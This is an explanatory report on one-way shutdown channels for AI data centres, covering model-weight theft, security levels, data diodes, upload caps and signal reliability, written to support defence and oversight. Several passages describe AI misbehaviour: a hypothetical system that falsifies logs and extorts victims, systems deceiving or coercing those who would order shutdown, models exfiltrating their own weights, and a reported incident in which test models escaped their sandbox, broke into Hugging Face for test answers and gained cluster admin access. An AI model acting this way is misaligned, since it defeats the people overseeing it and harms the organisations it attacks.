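# One-way remote shutdown channels for AI data centres

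## Remote shutdown and model theft: the background

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips on which companies train and run large AI models. A remote shutdown channel carries a shutdown order from someone outside the building to the equipment that the order stops. It is meant for cases where an AI system is doing harm and the people on site cannot or will not switch it off.

A remote shutdown order has to reach the data centre over some connection, and an ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways. Even a computer that only receives a file normally sends back acknowledgements. A thief could therefore use the same connection to copy data out, and the data most worth stealing is the model itself. Cutting the building off from outside networks helps protect the model but makes remote shutdown impossible. A one-way channel, a link on which the receiving end cannot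 send anything back, allows remote shutdown without giving a thief another way to take the model out.

### What a thief takes

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Finding good values for them, which is called training, is slow and expensive. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND is an American research institute, and its five security levels for model weights are now widely used terms. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model from scratch needs comparable computing power, the training data and the methods.

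Someone who copies the file needs far less. According to RAND, the thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of its parts. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's monitoring, usage limits and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to the copy. The thief can do whatever the developer could with the model, and nobody can recall the file once it has spread. According to RAND, by 2024 a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice.

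AI companies can also lose valuable things other than model weights. Rivals can imitate a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models this way. Distillation uses the service that the company keeps open for customers, so the design of a shutdown channel doesn't affect it. Research know-how is even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that know-how sits in documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers. A physical barrier at the edge of a building therefore makes most sense for protecting weights.

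### Why theft defeats shutdown

A shutdown switch acts on particular machines, so turning them off does not stop a copy of the model's weights from running on other machines.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the same distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They judge that shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". They are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread widely across personal computers, and the options they suggest for research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. In Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says of stopping a system locally, "You literally unplug a cable", but calls stopping one on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to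 do".

The size of the model offers some protection. RAND described frontier models, the most capable of their time, as taking up terabytes. A file that large is hard to move unnoticed and will not run on a laptop. But running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, observe that the sites able to run a given system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Barnett and colleagues list techniques that might limit the harm from a theft, such as models that run only on specific hardware, but they put these in their lowest class of readiness, for technology without a functional prototype.

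A shutdown channel that lets model weights leak undermines its own purpose, because the switch works only while its owner knows where every copy is.

### Where an AI system can be stopped

People often use "kill switch" to mean different things. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups the possibilities by the level at which someone intervenes, from the software through which a system acts down to the hardware and buildings it needs. Each level has an owner with the technical means to act there, who may not be the company that made the model. The owner can act narrowly or broadly. At the network level, an owner can block one address or many; at the level of physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader actions do more collateral damage, so *AI Kill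 Switches* recommends that officials look for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder of six rungs, with the costliest and least precise response last.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
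| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
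| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Many private parties control the paths, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

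A one-way shutdown channel belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder, as do the finer-grained hardware actions that Feldgoise and colleagues describe but the ladder omits. The channel can shut down chips, racks of chips and whole buildings at known locations. It does not close a user's account, find a copy of an AI system on an unknown server or cut a city's power. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutdown is unlikely to work at all if a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

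Colgan and colleagues consider remote shutdown most relevant to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts demanding payments presented as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. The original developer cannot intervene because the licence gave it no control over the adapted system or the machines. But the data centre's location is known, so a shutdown switch there would work.

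Their analysis also warns that a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry the order. An adversarial system would try to make several shutdown measures fail at once, so nobody should dismiss simultaneous failures as bad luck. A shutdown channel that depends on the same servers, accounts and software as the rest of the building can fail along with them.

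### Security levels and the sealed data centre

How much a shutdown channel adds to the risk of theft depends on how well the operator has protected the rest of the building. RAND grades security from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), with each level meant to withstand stronger attackers. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 adds most professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and RAND defines it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

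In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft of what reaching the top level would require in practice. It is meant to give AI companies the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft starts from an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network, on which a company develops, trains and internally uses its models. This network may span several sites joined by encrypted links, and all of its equipment stands in hardened rooms modelled on those the US government uses for secret material.

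The draft places "Weight Enclaves", the zones whose machines have direct access to the protected weights, inside the air-gapped network. Each enclave is confined to a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must be made on encrypted physical media.

Read literally, the draft's ban on external connections rules out an ordinary remote off-switch. The company could still send a shutdown order from another of its sites, since they share the sealed network, but a regulator or court could not reach the equipment without a connection that the standard forbids. The draft justifies the ban as protection against unauthorised access and exfiltration, which means moving data out of a protected system without permission. A one-way line into the building would address exfiltration but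 not unauthorised access, because someone could still send in a forged order.

Most data centres that serve AI models to the public are not sealed off in this way. RAND noted that common uses require a model to be available online at all times, so these data centres already have many outside connections, and a thief would have easier routes than a shutdown line. The argument for a one-way channel is strongest where the operator has sealed everything else, because an ordinary shutdown line might then be the only connection through which a thief could take the model.

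### Who might take the weights

The obvious thief is an outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues design against an operation equivalent to a thousand experts working for years, with skills years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND listed 38 methods that attackers could use, including stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. It also stressed that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. Even a perfect shutdown channel would prevent only attacks made through the channel itself.

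An insider starts from a better position than an outside attacker. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats, but they generally agreed that an organisation's own people are a significant source of risk. This risk includes outsiders as well as disgruntled staff, because someone with an employee's credentials or laptop can pass for that employee. For a shutdown channel, the most important insiders are the people who install and maintain it. They have reason to touch equipment on both sides of the barrier, and a technician can make a one-way link two-way by adding a second cable.

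Discussions of kill switches give less attention to the key-holder, the person or body able to issue a valid order to stop. This might be a company executive, a regulator or a foreign government under a treaty. The key-holder has a legitimate connection to the equipment, and if that connection runs both ways, they may be able to use it to copy a model as well as stop it. RAND warned that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. A government that held the key would also have a connection into the data centre, as would anyone who stole the key.

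The last candidate is the AI system itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to exfiltrate its own weights as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of the problem, and their first draft contains no measures specific to self-exfiltration. Unlike a human thief, the system is already running on the machines that hold the weights, and it may be able to send traffic over any link those machines can reach.

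### The incident of July 2026

Until 2026, AI systems broke out of their enclosures mostly in thought experiments and staged tests. That summer, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model, with some of the usual safeguards off. The models had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that was connected to the internet solely to download software packages.

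OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models found flaws in the package service and made it pass their requests to the outside world. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They had internet access by 8 July, and had also obtained it during earlier training runs. A security alert on 19 July, eleven days later, led OpenAI to uncover the activity. That same day, the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A system with this kind of access might interfere with a stop order that runs through ordinary software.

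OpenAI was able to stop the research model on the third rung of the ladder. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and ended researchers' access to it. According to the company, the models had been fixated on solving the test. OpenAI also still held the weights. The same steps would not have affected a copy running somewhere else.

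OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure. Those responses concern who may order a stop and how fast. The package service matters most for the design of the channel that carries the order, because OpenAI ran it to bring software in, but the models' requests went out through it.

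## Why the signal should only travel inward

OpenAI's package service needed a return path, a route for information to travel back out, because machines have to request the software they need. A shutdown switch can work without one because nobody inside the building has to request the stop command, and the equipment doesn't have to respond before it turns off.

### How much data has to move

All the bits in a stop command travel inward to the data centre. They have to identify the equipment that should stop and prove that the key-holder sent the command. A few hundred bits, say 600, are enough for both, and most of them are used for the proof, a digital signature that only the key-holder can produce.

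The shutdown command works without any signal travelling outward. The sender will want confirmation that the equipment has stopped, but that can come by another route, such as an inspector's visit. Ordinary network software uses automatic acknowledgements to decide whether to resend a message. A one-way channel has none, but the command is short enough that the sender can repeat it every second for hours.

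To steal a model over the shutdown link, a thief has to send all of it out of the building. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, about 13 billion times the size of the stop command. If the link carries signals only inward, the thief can't use it to send any of those bits out, and the switch loses only the ability to acknowledge the command.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. On a link that only carries data inward, that limit is zero. The limit holds however clever the attack is and however many of the computers inside the attacker controls.

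The speed of a return path determines how much damage it could do. The times in the table below are file sizes divided by link speeds, not measurements. They assume that the thief has sole use of the link and loses no capacity to errors. One column allows for compression, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could shrink weights 16- to 100-fold. The researchers tested the lower figure on a small model and did not fully evaluate the highest ones.

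| Link speed | 1-terabyte model | Same model, compressed 100-fold | 256-bit key | 600-bit stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | under a microsecond | under a microsecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 22 hours | under a millisecond | under a millisecond |
| 9,600 bits per second | 26 years | 96 days | 0.03 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | about 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

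Office networks commonly run at a gigabit per second, and old serial cables typically run at 9,600 bits per second. OpenAI's models had at least eleven days of internet access in July 2026 before an alert exposed them. In eleven days, a gigabit link could carry a 1-terabyte model more than a hundred times over. A megabit link could carry about an eighth of the model, or all of it if the thief had compressed it well.

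The table also shows that a shutdown channel does not need to be fast. At 9,600 bits per second, the stop command arrives in less than a tenth of a second. A designer can therefore make the channel slow as well as one-way. If a fault or a tampered part let signals back out through the same equipment, the low speed would still limit how much data could leave.

### Secrets as small as the command

Comparing sizes works for model weights because they are enormous, but not for secrets about as small as the stop command, the most important of which is a decryption key.

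Companies can encrypt weights when they store or move them, commonly with a 256-bit key. A thief might already have an encrypted copy, perhaps from a backup or from one of the encrypted drives that the draft SL5 standard prescribes for large transfers, and would then need only the key to use it. A return path of 1 bit per second would take 250,000 years to leak the model, but only 4 minutes and 16 seconds to leak the key.

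The dependable way to stop the key leaking over the shutdown link is to give the link no return path. No practical speed limit would solve the problem, because the operator would have to slow the return path to about one bit every 34 hours to make the key take a year to leak. Changing the key after a leak doesn't help either, because the old key still opens the stolen copy.

This attack requires the thief to obtain the encrypted file and also control a machine that can read the key. Better hardware could make the key much harder to reach. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for AI chips that keep their keys in a separate secure component and decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that the surrounding computer never has access to the keys or the decrypted weights. An attacker who took over that computer would have no key to send. But they concede that commercial chips still fall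 short of these requirements, and that the chips' makers don't claim to protect them against physical attack.

Other valuable secrets are larger than a key but smaller than a full model. A company may adapt a public model with a private add-on file that stores only the adjustments. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), an article accompanying the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, puts such files at 10 to 200 megabytes. A 100-megabyte file would pass through a 9,600-bit-per-second link in just under a day. Research know-how can be even smaller, and RAND notes that it can leak from a visible screen, so a speed limit chosen to protect model weights offers it little protection.

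### Secrecy and integrity

The theory of one-way information flow dates from the 1970s, when the US military wanted computers that could safely hold documents of different classifications. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for the Air Force in which every program and file has a secrecy level. A program may not read a file above its own level ("no read up") or write to a file below it ("no write down"). Without the second rule, a malicious program with top-secret access could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one. Under these rules, information can move up to more secret levels but never down.

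If the data centre is the high security level and the outside world is the low one, an inward one-way channel enforces the Bell-LaPadula rules in hardware. The link lets information in but cannot carry the weights out, even if every program in the building is malicious.

A few years later, Kenneth Biba published a model that protects integrity, the trustworthiness of data and programs, rather than secrecy. His rules reverse Bell and LaPadula's. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy than itself. Information can therefore move from trusted places to less trusted ones, but not the other way. Power plants often use one-way links that point outward because their operators worry more about someone tampering with the controls than reading the gauges.

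An AI data centre needs both kinds of protection. It holds secrets, so Bell-LaPadula permits only inward flow. It also runs equipment that nobody should tamper with, so Biba permits only outward flow as long as the outside world is untrusted. An operator who strictly followed both sets of rules would have no link at all, as in the sealed data centre.

A shutdown channel can satisfy both models only if its commands come from a source at least as trustworthy as the equipment they control. Digital signatures make this possible by letting the receiver accept the key-holder's commands, even over an untrusted network, and reject everything else.

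Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) ran into the same problem in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* with a related design, an AI terminal that runs its model locally and takes in data only through a one-way link, such as a satellite receiver with no transmitter. They argue that an attacker working over a network cannot reach the terminal, but this depends on their explicit assumption that it checks the signature on every message before doing anything else with it. Without that check, they say, an attacker who could influence the broadcast might exploit errors in the decoding software, exhaust the terminal's memory or slip in a corrupted model as an update. The check also means that everyone has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

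Their terminal has to accept large and varied inputs, including software updates. A shutdown receiver doesn't, so every stop command should have exactly the same length and the same fields in the same order. Attackers often get in through code that interprets complicated input, such as files that state their own length or need unpacking, and a fixed format leaves the receiver with almost nothing to interpret. The receiver counts the bits, checks the signature, compares the equipment number with its own, and discards anything that fails.

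A fixed form also limits what someone can do with a stolen signing key. They could switch off the equipment, which might be very costly, but not install software or alter the model. This protection would disappear if the operator also used the link for updates or general administration. An inward link that accepted arbitrary messages could even help with theft, by carrying instructions to malicious software already inside and probing for another route out.

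### Whether a capped return path is enough

The main alternative to a one-way channel is a two-way link with a strict limit on how fast data can leave. A small return path would let the equipment confirm that it had received the command, and according to the table above, leaking a model at 9,600 bits per second would take 26 years. A complete ban on outward traffic may therefore seem unnecessary.

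Upload limits are a serious idea that people have worked on for a few years. In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, set out a detailed version in which a data centre's outgoing cables could physically carry only a limited amount of data. Copying the weights out would then take a long time, even if every other defence failed. The paper also suggested making some of the incoming cables one-way. The author, who disclaimed any expertise in security, guessed that the scheme had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

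In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing data. At that stage, the controls mainly helped its security systems notice and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to move the model weights out unnoticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

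The draft SL5 standard goes further in its control SC-7(10). The number comes from a US government catalogue of security measures, where the entry requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and test whether they have succeeded. For the enclaves that hold model weights, Thiergart and colleagues add hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data. Operators choose the cap by working out how long it would take to steal the whole model. They still monitor traffic for hidden data, but the cap limits how fast data can leave even if the monitoring misses something.

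The draft states that SC-7(10) assumes the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately leaves the enclave. Where they are not, the operator needs other controls. The assumption is plausible for the draft's main use case, a company whose AI systems do research internally. Such a company can keep work that needs a lot of data inside the enclave and send out only summaries. It can also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out a plan for an experiment and have a weaker model outside carry it out.

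The assumption looks much weaker for a company that serves the public. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out roughly 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte, so a cap that lets all of that text through would delay a theft by only about a day. Both figures are rough guesses, but their ratio stays near one under a reader's estimates from other public figures. The reader suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and each data centre's daily output, and the article's author largely agreed.

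An estimate for individual machines leads to a similar conclusion. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) studied limits on the traffic between AI chips as a way to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. They calculate that a group of 72 chips answering users' questions needs to send out about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, leaking a 1-terabyte model would take just over eight days. A hundred such groups, each leaking a different part, would take about two hours.

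Researchers have found two ways to improve on this. One is to compress the legitimate output, so that the operator can lower the cap without cutting customers off. Text compresses much better than weights do. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that existing methods could extend the one-day delay to between five and ten days without changing the text, and to about 20 days if the model also rewrote its answers to be shorter.

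The other is to check that the output is genuine. A thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by subtly changing the wording. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed using a separate server to repeat the model's calculations with the same random numbers. It should produce nearly the same words, so any large discrepancy is suspicious. Small differences occur even on machines that haven't been tampered with, which leaves a thief some room to hide data. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut that room to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a 1-terabyte model, they estimate this would extend a one-day theft to more than 200 days.

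A cap on outgoing data is therefore the better tool wherever useful data has to leave. A company cannot ban outgoing traffic from a service that answers customers, and its researchers need to see their results. A cap turns a theft that might finish overnight into one that takes weeks or months, which gives staff time to notice it. By the time the theft finishes, the company may also have replaced the model with a better one.

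The reasoning behind SC-7(10) is that an upload limit should be as low as legitimate output allows. A shutdown channel only has to carry stop commands in and sends no replies to customers, so its legitimate output is zero. The same reasoning supports making the channel one-way.

A very low cap on outgoing data would probably work as well as a one-way channel against theft of the weights alone. But a return path of 9,600 bits per second would leak a decryption key almost instantly. It would also let an intruder who had taken over the machines use the model without stealing it, by putting questions to it and reading the answers from outside. By a simple calculation, 9,600 bits per second is enough for about 200 words of English per second. Redwood raised this concern about upload limits in general.

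Even a few bits can be useful. In experiments by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, a small model tried to solve a problem, then asked a much stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt and received a one-bit answer to each. Of the problems that the small model had first failed and the stronger model could solve, the small model then solved between 23% and 72% on the easier tests and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. Those figures overstate what the ten bits contributed, because the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On a set of programming tasks, for instance, it recovered 36% of the problems alone and 38% with the stronger model's answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a slow return path is worthless to a thief.

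A limit on outgoing data is also harder to trust than having no return path at all. Someone has to build and maintain the part that enforces the limit, and check that nobody has changed its setting. The equipment behind it can still transmit, unlike a receiver with no transmitter. Even a return path of a single bit per command, such as a light that shows whether the command arrived, could leak more than that bit if malicious software inside could choose when to switch the light on, because the timing would carry information too. An operator who wants confirmation would do better to get it from something that the protected machines don't control.

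### The data centre's other connections

Making the shutdown link one-way does not protect the building's other connections. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those that employees use, with measures such as limits on data transfer rates. If a data centre sends customers a terabyte of text every day, a thief can hide data in that text, so the direction of the shutdown link makes little difference to how much stolen data could leave.

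The operator of an ordinary data centre still has a reason to prefer a one-way channel, because a return path could bypass the caps and checks on customer traffic. The operator chooses and monitors its customer connections, but a regulator or another outside body might run the far end of the shutdown link, and the near end has to reach equipment that controls a great many machines. The operator would therefore have to monitor a return path as carefully as any other way out. With a one-way channel, it can concentrate that effort on the connections that have to send data out.

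## Hardware that carries a signal one way

An ordinary network socket contains a transmitter and a receiver. A link becomes one-way only if something stops the equipment inside the building from sending, and how far the operator can trust the link depends on what stops it.

Srinivasan and Vasu, whose AI terminal receives data by satellite, rank three ways of enforcing one-way reception. The strongest is a receiver with no transmit circuitry, which software cannot cause to transmit. The second is a certified data diode, a separate device whose hardware passes data in only one direction, so its guarantee doesn't depend on software either. The weakest is software policy, in which the receiver keeps an ordinary network card and rules on the machine and the surrounding network block outgoing traffic. Srinivasan and Vasu call this protection conditional because the card could still transmit if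 the rules failed. They have a stake in the design, having filed a provisional patent application on parts of it.

The table compares four ways to build the inward link of a shutdown channel.

| Link | What enters | What can leave | What enforces the direction | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data diode | Pulses of light | No data, as long as the inner end has no light source | A missing part | Someone adds a return fibre, or attacks the software behind the diode |
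| Relay or current loop | A current, on or off | Small electrical changes on the same wires, unless an optical isolator blocks them | The gap between two circuits | Someone cuts the wire, or reaches it and sends a false signal |
| Receive-only radio | A broadcast that anyone in range can pick up | No data by radio, because there is no transmitter | A missing part | Jamming, forged broadcasts, or shielding around the receiver |
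| Firewall rule | Whatever traffic the rule allows | Anything, if the rule changes | Software | A wrong setting or a break-in |

### Light through a fibre

A fibre-optic link normally uses two strands of glass, one for each direction, with a light source at one end of each strand and a detector at the other. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes making a data diode by removing the light source from one side and the matching detector from the other. In a shutdown channel, the side inside the data centre keeps only a detector, which turns incoming light into an electrical signal. No change to the software behind the detector can make it send data back.

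*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a working data diode that cost about $70 to build, whereas some commercial ones cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten took two converters that join copper network cables to fibre, and ran a fibre from the sending converter's light source to the receiving converter's detector. The sending converter would not work unless it detected incoming light, so they added a splitter that fed some of its own light back to it. They covered the receiving converter's unused light source with electrical tape.

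In a data centre, that tape would be a weak point. The receiving converter can still produce light, so a technician could create a return path in a minute by adding a second fibre. If the manufacturer has removed the light source, the technician would have to rebuild or replace the device, which is harder to do unnoticed.

There is some evidence that diodes resist attack. SERDP-ESTCP, which runs environmental research programmes for the US Defense Department, reported that a low-cost diode made by Fend blocked testers' attempts to transmit in the reverse direction. Fend took part in the project, alongside an Army engineering laboratory.

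### A wire and a relay

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current through the magnet's coil moves a set of contacts, which open or close a separate circuit. A current loop is similar, except that the receiver reads the current directly instead of using it to move a switch.

A simple relay carries one bit, stop or don't stop. It runs no software and interprets no messages, so there is very little to attack. But one bit cannot hold a digital signature, so anyone who can reach the wire can send the command. A relay therefore suits the last few metres of a shutdown channel, inside a guarded area. Another device can check the stop command's signature before the relay passes the result to the power equipment.

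A pair of wires can also carry signals back out. Equipment at the inner end can change how much current it draws, and someone measuring the current outside can read those changes as a signal. Some industrial sensors use this effect to send readings along the wires that power them. The usual remedy is an optical isolator, a component a few millimetres long with a light source on one side and a detector on the other. The outside circuit can only switch the light on and off, so signals travel inward but not back out.

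### A radio that cannot transmit

Srinivasan and Vasu's prototype uses a satellite dish and a receiver with no transmitter. A single satellite can cover a continent, so one broadcast could reach every data centre that a key-holder oversees. The satellite link has no cable for an attacker to cut. Such links typically carry 20 to 100 megabits per second, far more than a stop command needs.

Some broadcast receivers don't qualify as one-way hardware. For example, a 5G device only receives when it uses a mobile network's broadcast mode, but it still contains a working transmitter, so Srinivasan and Vasu rate it as conditional.

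They concede that their design cannot send a terminal an emergency kill signal on demand, because every message has to wait for the next broadcast cycle. An operator could solve this by reserving airtime for the shutdown channel and keeping the cycle short.

Radio also exposes the channel to people outside the site. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance on industrial control systems that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with partner agencies in January 2026, warns that a wireless network extends beyond the edge of a site, so fences and guards can't protect it. If the network is badly configured, an attacker may be able to insert traffic as well as listen.

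### A firewall rule

A firewall filters network traffic. An operator can set one to admit incoming traffic and block everything going out, using equipment the data centre already has. NCSC treats such rules as the simplest way to enforce one-way traffic, and suggests that sites facing serious threats consider enforcing it in hardware.

Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a data diode, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can take it over and rewrite the rules. A careless administrator can also change the rules by accident. Software also failed to contain OpenAI's models in July 2026.

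### Whether a distant attacker can reach the receiver

Srinivasan and Vasu state as a theorem that their terminal has an empty remote attack surface, meaning that it has no entry points for a remote attacker. To prove this, they label each entry point by what an attacker needs to reach it, such as a network connection, a line of sight or physical contact. For the broadcast receiver, the attacker needs radio equipment near the antenna. Only entry points reachable over a network count as remote, and the terminal has no network connection, so it has no remote entry points.

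The result depends heavily on who counts as a remote attacker. Srinivasan and Vasu define one as someone with no physical presence at the site, who may control any network and have a state's hacking abilities, but may not operate a radio transmitter close to the antenna. This definition doesn't specify how to classify someone using a powerful transmitter far away. In a note, they acknowledge that signals can reach the antenna from a significant distance, and they class the sender as a physical attacker because the attack uses radio equipment rather than a network. A hostile state broadcasting from another country would therefore count as a "physical" attacker. Srinivasan and Vasu also exclude an attacker who takes over the broadcaster, because they treat that as a supply-chain threat.

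The theorem follows from these definitions, but it doesn't rule out someone far away sending the receiver a signal. Only the signature check stops a forged broadcast from doing harm. The outward direction is the one that matters for the model weights, and Srinivasan and Vasu's argument about it is stronger because it relies on the absence of a transmitter.

The paper overreaches when it extends its results to software policy. It argues that an attacker cannot move through a network to a terminal that isn't on the network. It calls this the result with the fewest assumptions, because it requires only that the terminal have no network interface. But a terminal that relies on software policy does have one, so the argument does not apply to it.

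The theorem is also about breaking into the terminal, but someone who wants to keep a dangerous AI system running only has to keep the stop command from reaching the shutdown receiver.

### Sending without replies

A one-way channel allows no acknowledgements or requests to resend lost data. It also rules out TCP, the protocol behind much of the internet's traffic, because TCP requires two computers to complete a three-step handshake before they exchange data. Even the routine computers use to find each other's hardware addresses fails, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand.

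*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* explains that diodes that have to support protocols that expect replies usually come with extra software on each side to imitate the missing replies. The sender's acknowledgement then comes from software on its own side of the diode. This could be dangerous in a shutdown channel, because the key-holder's screen might show that a stop command had arrived when it had never crossed the diode. A simpler protocol such as UDP, which sends data packets without expecting replies, avoids this false confirmation.

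Without acknowledgements, the sender has to decide in advance how many copies to send. If each copy is lost independently with probability p, the probability of losing all n copies is pⁿ. With a 10% loss rate and six copies, that is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Because the stop command is so short, the sender can repeat it enough times to overcome much worse losses. If nine copies in ten went missing, the sender would need 132 copies to bring the failure rate below one in a million. At one copy per second, that would take just over two minutes.

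Error correction is more efficient than repetition for long messages. The sender calculates extra packets from the original ones, and the receiver can rebuild the whole message if enough packets of either kind arrive. A 600-bit stop command fits in a single packet, so repeating it is simpler. Error correction is still useful inside the packet, especially over radio, where noise can flip individual bits. A single wrong bit would make the signature check fail, but a few extra bits let the receiver correct the error before the check.

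The one-in-a-million figure depends on the losses being independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their home-made diode and recorded which packets went missing. In their baseline tests on Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, but its software read them too slowly and its memory buffer overflowed. Losses from other causes affected only about one packet in 50 million. These were also clustered, with as many as 109 packets missing from one transfer.

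Six copies sent back to back could therefore all be lost in the same gap. Story and den Besten recommend leaving some distance between data and its backup. None of their test transfers failed when their own program sent each block of 100 packets twice. Error correction needed more redundant data than its theory suggests. Lidi, an open-source program from the French cybersecurity agency, adds 2% of error-correction data by default, and 0.7% of its transfers failed. All 10,000 transfers succeeded once the researchers had raised the amount of error-correction data to 50%.

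A receiver that handles only occasional stop commands should rarely fall behind, unless an attacker floods it with junk data. The sender can also space the copies out over minutes or hours, so a brief fault can't affect all of them.

Jamming is a harder problem. A jammer transmits noise on the receiver's frequency so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. While a strong enough jammer is running, every copy is lost, so p and pⁿ are both 1 however many copies the sender transmits.

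The same reasoning applies to any fault that lasts as long as the sender keeps trying. If the probability of such a fault is q, the overall probability of failure is q + (1 − q)pⁿ, which is never lower than q. If q is one in a thousand, the failure rate is about one in a thousand whether the sender transmits six copies or six hundred. An attacker can also choose when to start jamming, so the channel is most likely to be blocked when somebody needs it.

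A second channel that fails for different reasons does more good than extra copies of the first. To block both a satellite link and a buried fibre, for example, an attacker would have to jam the radio signal and cut the cable. The equipment could also stop if it goes too long without receiving a signal, so that jamming would cause a shutdown instead of preventing one.

### Getting a radio signal into a shielded room

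The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) rules out radio reception in Red Zones, the hardened rooms that hold the sealed network. It bans wireless devices there and calls for any wireless parts in other equipment to be removed or disabled. It also requires radio shielding around the rooms to keep electronic signals from escaping, and this shielding would stop a satellite receiver inside from working because it also blocks incoming radio waves.

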